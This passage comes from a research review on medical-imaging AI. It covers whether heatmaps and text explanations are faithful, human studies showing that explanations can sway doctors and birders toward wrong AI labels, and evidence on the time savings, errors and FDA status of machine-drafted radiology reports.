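The published figures only partly support this contrast. They include the classifiers' results for the outlines, but not for the boxes or the correlation with covered patches. Even for the outlines, the difference is not clear-cut. One classifier's heatmap had 21% of its brightness inside the outline, about the same as the best vision-language model's. The brightest point of that classifier's heatmap fell inside the outline 12.5 percentage points more often than for shuffled heatmaps. For one version of MedGemma, a heatmap that combines attention with derivatives had an advantage of 17.1 points.

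The patch test is stronger evidence against the vision-language models' heatmaps, because it measures what changed the answer. On a second dataset, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. On both datasets, a patch's brightness was almost no guide to whether the answer depended on that area.

A report's text can be right even when its heatmap is wrong. A model can correctly report an effusion because of the haze at the base of the lung while its attention map highlights the shoulder. The patch test gives some support for this possibility, since the basic MedGemma depended on the right area somewhat more than its heatmap suggested. The areas inside the radiologists' boxes accounted for 14.8% of the measured effect on its answer, compared with 8.7% of its attention.

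CheXagent-2 did not provide an attention map, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested only its answers. On one dataset, covering the area a radiologist had boxed affected the answers much more than covering a random area of the same size. On another, there was no clear difference. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept that medical models may use the right region, and claim only that a heatmap cannot show that they do.

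A more direct test would keep the prompt the same, replace an X-ray that shows an effusion with one that does not, and check whether the generated report still includes an effusion.

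## When do explanations persuade people of wrong answers?

In some experiments, explanations persuaded people to accept wrong labels, and in one of these the participants ranked the most misleading kind of explanation highest. In other experiments, explanations improved people's decisions. The outcome seems to depend on how much readers know, what they can check for themselves and how often the advice is right. A doctor with a patient waiting cannot test an explanation by swapping X-rays or blacking out regions, and has to decide whether to accept the label without doing so.

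### Sentences about birds

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested sentences from a later version of the 2016 bird generator on 136 people, most of them recruited through birding and conservation groups or for their work with nature. They used a short identification test to divide the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

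Each participant named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's label and an explanation. About half of the participants got explanations written in sentences, and the others got the three training photographs that were most similar according to the classifier's features. The label was right for six photographs and wrong for six, although the classifier had labeled 86% of the candidate photographs correctly. Half of the explanations in each group of six were correct.

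Morrison and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the AI had named, whether or not it fitted the bird in the picture. If the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, for example, an accurate description of an orange-crowned warbler counted as correct.

| Participants | Explanation | Right alone | Right with the AI |
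|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | sentence | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts | photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Experts | sentence | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts | photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Someone who copied every label would have scored 50%. The non-experts scored close to that, so they probably copied many of them. The experts did better than the AI and better than they had done alone, which means they rejected some of the wrong labels.

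Errors in the sentences had little effect. When the AI was right and a non-expert had started with the wrong species, a correct sentence made the non-expert only 3 percentage points more likely to switch than an incorrect sentence did, a difference that could easily be chance. For photographs, the difference was 26 points. A regression in the paper suggests that correct sentences helped non-experts more than experts, but the result is only just significant.

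Photographs could also mislead experts. When the AI was wrong and an expert had started with the right species, the expert kept that answer 57% of the time if the example photographs did not match the AI's label, but only 29% of the time if all three did. Several participants said that three matching pictures looked like strong evidence. There was no such pattern for sentences. A mismatched photograph is also easier to notice than a wrong detail in a sentence. For example, a reader can only tell that a grey head on a cerulean warbler is a mistake if they know that the species doesn't have one.

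These results don't show that sentences are harmless. Every participant got some explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a sentence from the effect of the label alone. Non-experts also rarely started with a right answer that they could be persuaded to abandon. Those who read sentences had named the bird correctly in only about 21 of 336 cases before seeing the label.

Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations by adding words such as "definitely" or "might be". The tone made no detectable difference to decisions, even though 31 participants said they wanted it to reflect the AI's confidence.

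People find some wrong labels much harder to reject than others. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), the errors users most often accepted were mix-ups between look-alikes, such as a California gull labelled as a western gull. An explanation that mentions a white head and a yellow bill would fit both species.

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. The users preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, which they found closest to how people explain an identification. They also hoped explanations would help them decide when to trust the app. The study measured only their preferences, so it can't show whether the explanations they preferred would have helped them make that decision.

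### People can feel informed by an unfaithful explanation

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness instead, although they call it correctness. They used abstract curves so that none of their 200 participants could use prior knowledge. A simulated AI put each curve in class A if one particular stretch had a peak and in class B if that stretch had a dip. The stretch was in a different place on every curve, and the rest of the curve had random peaks and dips of similar size.

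A heatmap showed participants which stretch of each curve to look at. For one group, it marked the right stretch, apart from some added noise. For the other three, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

With fully faithful heatmaps, they predicted 69.0% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The drop between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but by 70% the heatmaps had lost most of their value.

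Participants' confidence in their own understanding fell much less. At 55% overlap, 37% of them still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully faithful heatmaps. Even with fully faithful heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, and 11 of those 23 couldn't name the rule the AI used.

This test used heatmaps and artificial data, and sentences may work differently. Baer and colleagues also summarise a follow-up to the bird study, in which people identified architectural styles using textual explanations from an AI. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy both while the AI was helping them and when they later worked alone.

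### Eighty X-rays, with and without reasons

Kayser and colleagues included advice without an explanation when they tested their X-ray system, which had learned from the MIMIC-NLE sentences. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, aiming for people who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Such people know enough to disagree with an AI but can still benefit from it.

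Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one they saw some information about the patient and a single suggestion from the AI, such as pneumonia, and answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions, in random order:

- the suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the suggestion with a sentence
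- the suggestion with both.

The same classifier made all the suggestions, so a difference between conditions should come from the explanations. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next. The most accurate fifth of participants earned double pay.

The radiologists' ratings of correctness allowed Kayser and colleagues to divide the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half. Combined with right or wrong advice, this gives four cases:

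| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | *Revealing*: poor reasons can expose the error | *Misleading*: good observations support a wrong diagnosis |
| **Right advice** | *Confusing*: poor reasons cast doubt on a right diagnosis | *Convincing*: good reasons support a right diagnosis |

A misleading explanation can correctly describe the size and position of a real opacity but attribute it to the wrong condition. In one of the study's examples, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly.

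The published differences come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between X-rays:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=F_{ij}+u_i+v_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that participant $i$ judges X-ray $j$ correctly. $F_{ij}$ combines the effects of the kind of explanation, its correctness and whether the advice was right, while $u_i$ stands for the participant's skill and $v_j$ for how easy the X-ray is. These are the main differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

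| Situation | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | text against heatmap | −6.2 |
| Wrong advice | text against both together | −7.3 |
| Right advice, less correct explanation | text against heatmap | +6.6 |
| Right advice, less correct explanation | text against both together | +5.7 |
| Revealing or convincing explanation | both together against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Revealing or convincing explanation | both together against text | +7.1 |
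| Revealing or convincing explanation | both together against heatmap | +4.5 |

The results in the first four rows share a cause: sentences made people more inclined to agree with the AI. Participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time when it gave a sentence and 63.8% of the time, on average, in the other conditions. This helped when the AI was right for poor reasons and hurt when it was wrong. It hurt most with misleading explanations, which made people 10.1% more likely to accept the wrong suggestion than no explanation did.

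The four conditions did not differ significantly over all 80 X-rays, because the gains and losses cancelled out. When advice is right 70% of the time, a gain of only 3.1 points on the right suggestions offsets a loss of 7.3 points on the wrong ones, so an average over all cases can hide over-reliance.

Heatmaps worked differently. Low-rated ones helped people notice when the AI was wrong, perhaps because a bright patch in an odd place is easy to see, but they also made people doubt the AI when it was right. In the misleading and confusing cases, where a good heatmap came with wrong advice or a poor one with correct advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation.

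Showing text and a heatmap together gave the best results when the explanation and advice were both right or both wrong (the "convincing" and "revealing" cases). Estimated accuracy in those cases was 76.5% with text alone, which implies about 84% with both. But showing only these explanations would require knowing in advance whether the advice is right. When only one of the two was right (the "misleading" and "confusing" cases), accuracy was 3.9 points lower with both text and a heatmap than with neither, though this difference could be due to chance.

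The participants' opinions did not match these results. They gave text the best average rank (1.85, where 1 is best), followed by text with heatmap (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmap alone (3.11). They also rated text highest on all five qualities in the survey. They thought the AI was 17% less accurate when it gave heatmaps than when it gave sentences, although it was the same AI. Text was thus the most plausible kind of explanation and also led people to accept the most wrong suggestions. Adding a heatmap to the text took hardly any more time, at 43.1 seconds per X-ray compared with 42.8 for text alone and 36.0 for no explanation.

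Many of these differences are significant only at the 5% level before correcting for the number of comparisons, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Participants also worked online and were not responsible for a patient.

### Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning

An experiment published in 2026 seems to point the other way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each assess 20 cases. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

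A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others got advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last two formats were each about 200 words long.

In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed more masses in her liver. The step-by-step text linked the long blindness, the mass and the spread to other organs, and ended with a diagnosis of melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list of possible diagnoses had "metastatic carcinoma" first, followed by four alternatives.

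Radiologists shown an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those shown short answers and 9.7 points more accurate than those shown lists. Neither short answers nor lists were significantly better than no AI.

However, the format also changed GPT-4's diagnoses, and the step-by-step version was right most often. The next table shows how often GPT-4 was right and how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. For lists, the table counts only the first diagnosis.

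| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Matched right advice, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Matched right advice, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Matched wrong advice, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Matched wrong advice, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the advice is right. Their figures fit this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with lists, but not when it is compared with short answers, because radiologists in the step-by-step and short-answer groups followed wrong advice about equally often. The step-by-step group differed in receiving right advice more often and in accepting it even when the explanation contained errors. These radiologists trusted the advice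 more, which helped because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

The lists may have misled radiologists, most of whom ended up with GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give a false impression of completeness. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. Its first choice was wrong in seven cases with lists and only four with step-by-step reasoning, and radiologists might have got some of those seven wrong without any advice. The researchers didn't record the radiologists' opinions before showing them the advice, so a match doesn't prove that they followed it.

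Two further analyses tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the quality of the advice, with different results. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than short answers in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But it had no significant advantage in an analysis of only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with short answers. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction removes the cases in which advice made the biggest difference. Even so, the experiment is better evidence for asking GPT-4 to reason step by step than it is that reading the reasoning makes doctors more critical.

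### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A smaller study by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, looked at the quality of the reasons. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, 10 readers of varying expertise evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. In one set-up, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right only 27% of the time.

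Better-rated reasons made readers less likely to reject right suggestions, but also more likely to accept wrong ones. The odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion was 1.71. If this applies to one step on the rating scale, a reader who would have accepted 30% of wrong suggestions would accept about 42% after an improvement of one step. (The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.73.)

One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour in the chest wall. The model misdiagnosed it as a synovial sarcoma, a kind of cancer, but described its position and appearance well enough that the explanation scored 4 out of 5. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a rare fungal infection and its explanation was excellent. Three of five readers had started with a wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one.

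Expertise was associated with lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). In the same example, this would lower the reader's chance of accepting one from 30% to about 19%. With only 10 readers, though, the effect of expertise is hard to separate from other differences between individuals.

Experts may also have less to gain from good advice. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that marks on chest X-rays clearly helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine but helped radiologists only slightly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a similar pattern among brain-scan readers who typed their own findings into a language model. More experienced readers got more accurate suggestions, but their own accuracy improved less.

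### Boxes, similar cases and heatmaps

Explanations without text can also mislead. The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* summarises a 2024 experiment in which 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area, which the researchers call a local explanation, or similar images from earlier cases, which they call a global explanation.

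| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped when the AI's advice was right, and doctors decided faster with them. But whether the advice was right mattered far more than how the AI explained it. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. The summary gives no figure for doctors who had no advice or no explanation.

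AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammogram study in which heatmaps did much better. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, first without AI, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw an altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% of the time with them.

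The heatmaps always came last, so part of this improvement may reflect practice or growing suspicion of the AI. Altering the recommendations could also have given the heatmaps an advantage. If the heatmaps still showed what had led to the original recommendation, they would not have matched the altered one, and a careful reader might have noticed. Readers would not have that clue when the AI makes a real mistake, because the heatmap would show the computation that caused it.

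### Why the results differ

The three experiments on text in medical imaging differ in many ways at once:

| | Kayser and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 85 doctors and students, mostly not radiologists | 101 radiologists | 10 readers, more and less expert |
| Material | chest X-ray with patient information | CT or MRI with case description | several kinds of chest image |
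| Explanation | sentence, heatmap or both | short answer, list or steps | reasons of varying quality |
| Advice right | 70% | 65% to 80% | 27% or 76% |
| Answer | agreement with one suggestion | diagnosis in own words | choice of diagnosis, before and after advice |

Lack of expertise may be part of why explanations persuade people of wrong answers, but it can't be the whole reason. Someone who has read thousands of scans can tell when a chain of reasoning goes wrong, and a medical student may not. Song's results and those of the expert bird watchers support this. However, radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience made wrong diagnoses at a very high rate when shown Spitzer's lists.

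Whether readers can check the reasons may matter more. In Kayser's experiment, a sentence such as "patchy opacity at the left base" is a claim about faint shades of grey, and a non-specialist who can't see the opacity may assume that the AI can. A heatmap at least shows where to look, which may be why adding one to the sentence reduced over-reliance. Many of the facts in Spitzer's step-by-step texts came from the written case description, so a radiologist could check the reasoning against the description and textbook knowledge without finding anything new in the image.

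The length and structure of an explanation could matter too. A single sentence gives one reason without showing how it leads to the diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning gives readers more places to spot an error, but takes longer to read. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the length of the texts and answers, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6.

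Kayser and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues changed both, so their headline figure includes the benefit of better advice. Neither experiment tested the other's main comparison, because Spitzer's had no heatmaps and Kayser's had no step-by-step reasoning.

Kayser's and Spitzer's results conflict less than they first appear to, and both can be true. In both experiments, the format people trusted most was helpful when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kayser's participants did worse with text than with heatmaps, while Spitzer's radiologists did about as well with long reasoning as with a short answer.

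The results conflict more directly on whether better explanations make wrong advice more dangerous. They did in Kayser's and Song's experiments, but in Spitzer's, radiologists followed wrong advice somewhat less often when the explanation was correct, both for lists (63.3% versus 80.0%) and for short answers (25.0% versus 30.6%). Spitzer's percentages come from a handful of cases that may have differed in difficulty, so they are weak evidence against the other two studies.

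### Thirteen studies of doctors' performance

Evidence from other areas of medicine is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 articles reporting experiments on how health professionals use AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of the articles measured whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that people did worse than with unexplained advice.

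A count like this gives small and large studies equal weight, and some of the six may have been too small to detect an effect. The review also defines explanation broadly, as anything the researchers intended to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions. This can include heatmaps, similar cases and information about a model's overall performance, so the count provides little evidence about text in particular. Only three of the 45 studies used large language models. The search ended in May 2025, before the experiments by Spitzer and Song, and Song's would have been too small to include.

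The individual findings fit the pattern in the X-ray experiments better than the totals do. Two studies found that explanations made clinicians accept more right advice, while three found that explanations were more likely to harm performance when the AI was wrong. Explanations increased trust in four studies, decreased it in three and did not change it in three. Some of the decreases were desirable because the advice being explained was wrong.

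Expertise did not have a consistent effect on how much clinicians gained from AI. Nine studies found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Both studies that looked at whether experts were less likely to follow wrong advice found that they were. Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

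## What happens when radiologists work from machine-written drafts?

A machine-written draft looks like a finished report, which the radiologist compares with the images, edits and signs. Several studies have found that this saves time, especially on normal images. Its effect on mistakes is less clear, because few researchers have tested what radiologists do when the draft is wrong.

Companies offer drafts as a way to reduce growing backlogs. Aidoc (2026), which sells radiology software to hospitals, cites a study in which the wait for outpatient images to be read more than doubled between 2014 and 2023.

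### How much time do drafts save?

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied drafts in live patient care at Northwestern Medicine, where they all worked. Across 11,980 X-ray readings with drafts, documentation was 15.5% more efficient. Radiologists who rated the reports found no change in accuracy or writing quality. The study was observational, so readings with and without drafts may have differed in other ways.

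Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, found a much larger reduction in reporting time at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays with it after a four-week break. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

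The Changi software combined commercial products from Lunit and DeepTek. None of the researchers worked for either company. The software listed possible findings, each with a heatmap and a probability, and the radiologist accepted or rejected them one by one. The software then put the accepted findings into an editable template rather than writing free text.

The radiologists at Changi probably saved less time than the measurements showed. They had seen the X-rays before, and different computer systems timed the sessions with and without AI. Without AI, the median time was exactly 2 minutes for normal, non-urgent and urgent X-rays alike, which suggests that the system used in those sessions recorded only whole minutes.

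Other measurements vary widely. The next table includes two from the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* and two from Huang, Zhu and Ni's (2026) review of 101 studies, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. The brain tumour figures come from *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* and show one experienced reader's average over 30 cases.

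| Task | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, draft report | 34.2 | 19.8 |
| Chest X-ray, AI detection of findings | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Brain tumour MRI, AI-assisted report | 86 | 56 |
| Brain MRI, help with the impression | 61 | 53 |
| Editing an impression | 12.2 | 18.3 |

The corresponding author of the study in the first row worked for the company that developed the model. The second row is based on 18,680 chest X-rays. Reading time fell only for images on which the AI found nothing, from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When the AI found something, reading took 18.4 seconds without the AI and 18.6 with it.

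The Changi results follow the same pattern. For normal X-rays, the median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. For the 28 most urgent ones, it fell only from 3 minutes to just under 2. Drafts seem to save the most time on X-rays with little to report, so radiologists also have less time on those to notice that the draft has missed something.

### Can corrections use up the time saved?

The last row of the table, from a 2024 study by Serapio and colleagues, is the main evidence that they can. In that study, a language model drafted impressions from existing written findings. Radiologists spent about six seconds longer editing these drafts than in the comparison condition, and changed 12.3 words instead of 5.7.

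However, radiologists also had words to change in the comparison condition, so they appear to have been editing an impression that another radiologist had written rather than writing one from scratch. If so, the study shows that the model's drafts needed more correction than a colleague's text. Writing an impression unaided might still have taken longer than 18 seconds.

Checking a draft takes time even if the radiologist changes nothing. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are real. A draft with many doubtful findings would require the same work.

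Huang, Zhu and Ni judged the evidence on time saved to be of very low certainty. They considered none of the 101 studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias, and only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. They also had serious doubts about how researchers had handled failed or unusable drafts. A study that leaves out such drafts will overstate the time saved, because a radiologist who receives one has to start again.

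### Do radiologists make fewer mistakes with a draft?

The largest study so far suggests that they do. It evaluates First Read, a commercial product that Aidoc is developing. The results come from an Aidoc announcement of 30 November 2026, which appeared in Imaging Technology News as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had started as drafts. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system in which one radiologist grades another's reading.

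| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc describes the differences in discrepancies as reductions of 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays, which amount to about 20 fewer per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. That would be a worthwhile gain in a busy hospital. The reviewers were blinded, so they could not knowingly favour the assisted reports.

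Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and how to interpret its results depends on its design. If radiologists used First Read more often for simple cases, the assisted reports would have fewer discrepancies even if the drafts had no effect. If reviewers could see the finished report while they looked at the images, they could miss an omission for the same reason the first radiologist did.

A prospective study of less experienced readers found smaller gains. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's images, one with a draft from the system Janus-Pro-CXR and the other without. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before doctors used them. The average quality score was 4.36 with the draft and 4.12 without it, and the average score for agreement on the RADPEER scale was 4.30 with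 the draft and 4.14 without it. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but better wording can raise the average quality score without reducing the number of missed findings.

In the chest X-ray study in the first row of the timing table, radiologists had higher sensitivity for individual findings when they worked from drafts. They detected 90.8% of cases of a widened mediastinum with drafts and 84.3% without.

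Unedited AI reports still contain many errors for a radiologist to catch. In a chest X-ray study that Huang, Zhu and Ni summarise, readers marked missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. They marked false findings in 11.3% of ratings for AI reports and 9.7% for radiologists' reports. These drafts could reduce mistakes if the radiologist and the software miss different things and the radiologist still examines the whole image.

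### Why light editing is hard to interpret

The main worry is that drafts change how radiologists look at the image. A fluent report that describes a normal chest leads the radiologist to expect a normal image before they have finished looking. If the draft contains a false finding, such as a small effusion on the left, the radiologist can check the base of the left lung and delete the sentence. If the draft omits a nodule, there is no sentence to check, so the radiologist has to find the nodule without help from the draft, after reading a description that suggests nothing is there.

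At Changi, radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases, but added a finding that the AI had not flagged in only 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. That inference is reasonable for false findings, though the software also forced the radiologists to decide on each suggestion. The evidence is much weaker for omissions, because the low rate of additions could mean either that the AI rarely missed anything or that the radiologists missed the same things.

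The Changi design could help distinguish these possibilities, because the same radiologists had already reported the same X-rays without AI. If a nodule appears in the first report but not in the second, another reader could check whether it is there. Sridharan and colleagues did not assess diagnostic accuracy but recommend that future studies do.

Editing records alone cannot show whether radiologists check machine-written drafts. In an invented example, two radiologists each receive 100 drafts, ten of which omit a nodule. One checks every image and adds nine of the missing nodules, while the other signs every draft unread. The hospital's records show nine edited drafts for the first radiologist and none for the second, but a careful radiologist who received 100 correct drafts would also have made no edits. A short time per report would not prove that the drafts went unchecked either, since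 a correct draft is quick to approve.

### Drafts with planted errors

Researchers can distinguish good drafts from poor checking by deliberately inserting errors into drafts and counting how many remain in the signed reports. A good experiment would randomly assign each image a correct draft, a draft with an omission, a draft with a false finding, or no draft. The group without drafts is essential because radiologists miss some findings even when they work without drafts.

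*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot study that compared reports started from simulated AI drafts, some containing intentional errors, to reports started from a normal template. Reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template. The researchers concluded that drafts may save time without lowering accuracy, even when some contain errors.

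The study had only 30 reports written from drafts, with about eight errors in total, and 29 written from templates, with about eleven. Given how much the reports varied, the results are compatible with anything from 0.45 fewer errors per report with drafts to 0.23 more. An increase of 0.23 would be serious, since the template reports averaged only 0.38. The pilot therefore can't rule out substantial harm, and the researchers call for a large trial with real AI drafts.

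The evidence of harm is stronger for wrong suggestions that were not full drafts. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with an AI's suggested rating of how suspicious it was. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

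Part of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped radiologists, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones compared with no AI. Copying a suggested rating is also easier than approving a report, because the radiologist has only one thing to decide. Still, experience offered only partial protection. The same paper cites earlier work in which incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had identified unaided.

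Even if omissions in drafts mislead radiologists, drafts can reduce the total number of missed findings. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the draft omits a finding that is present. If radiologists miss the finding at a rate of $m_1$ when the draft omits it and $m_2$ when the draft mentions it, their overall miss rate is

$$m=q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_2$$

Suppose radiologists miss a finding in 20% of cases without a draft, 50% when the draft omits it and 5% when the draft mentions it. Drafts then reduce misses as long as they omit the finding in fewer than a third of cases. If drafts omit 10% of effusions, radiologists will miss 9.5% of them, less than half as many as without drafts. If drafts omit 90% of cases of a rare tumour, radiologists will miss 45.5%, more than twice as many as without drafts.

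These rates are invented, but report generators do tend to leave out rare findings, as Maye-Lasserre and colleagues showed for CT. An overall discrepancy rate like the one in the First Read study could therefore fall while radiologists get worse at finding rare diseases. To detect this, researchers would have to plant omissions of both common and rare findings in the drafts.

### What has the FDA decided?

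In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation for drafting chest X-ray reports. According to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026), the product would write preliminary reports on more than 100 findings, and a radiologist would still have to approve each report. The designation does not cover CT, which Aidoc's November study also included.

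AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* explains that the FDA uses the designation to speed up access to technologies that could significantly improve the diagnosis of severe diseases and that address an unmet need. The designation does not permit Aidoc to market the product, and the company still described First Read as investigational on 30 November.

Another Aidoc product, which triages abdominal CT scans, has gone through both stages. The FDA designated it a breakthrough device in August 2025, and Imaging Technology News (2026) reported its clearance the following January. The clearance number begins with a K, which indicates the 510(k) route, where a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Triage software flags scans that may need attention sooner, so evidence that it works does not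 show that a related model can write an accurate report.

Harrison.ai's newer drafting model, Harrison.Rad 2, has reportedly received a Breakthrough Device Designation too. On 1 December, Yesil wrote that it was still investigational (*FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*, 2026). In preliminary reader studies, it cut reporting time by 49% and identified 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed without it. A regulator would also need to know how many abnormalities radiologists find unaided but miss when the draft leaves them out.

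Northwestern's radiologists worked from drafts in live care before First Read received its designation, and Lunit's detection software was already on the market when Changi tested it. A regulator can test the Changi system separately on each of the ten kinds of finding it covers. Such tests would not be enough for a model that writes free text, because it can also invent a comparison with an earlier scan or get a location wrong.
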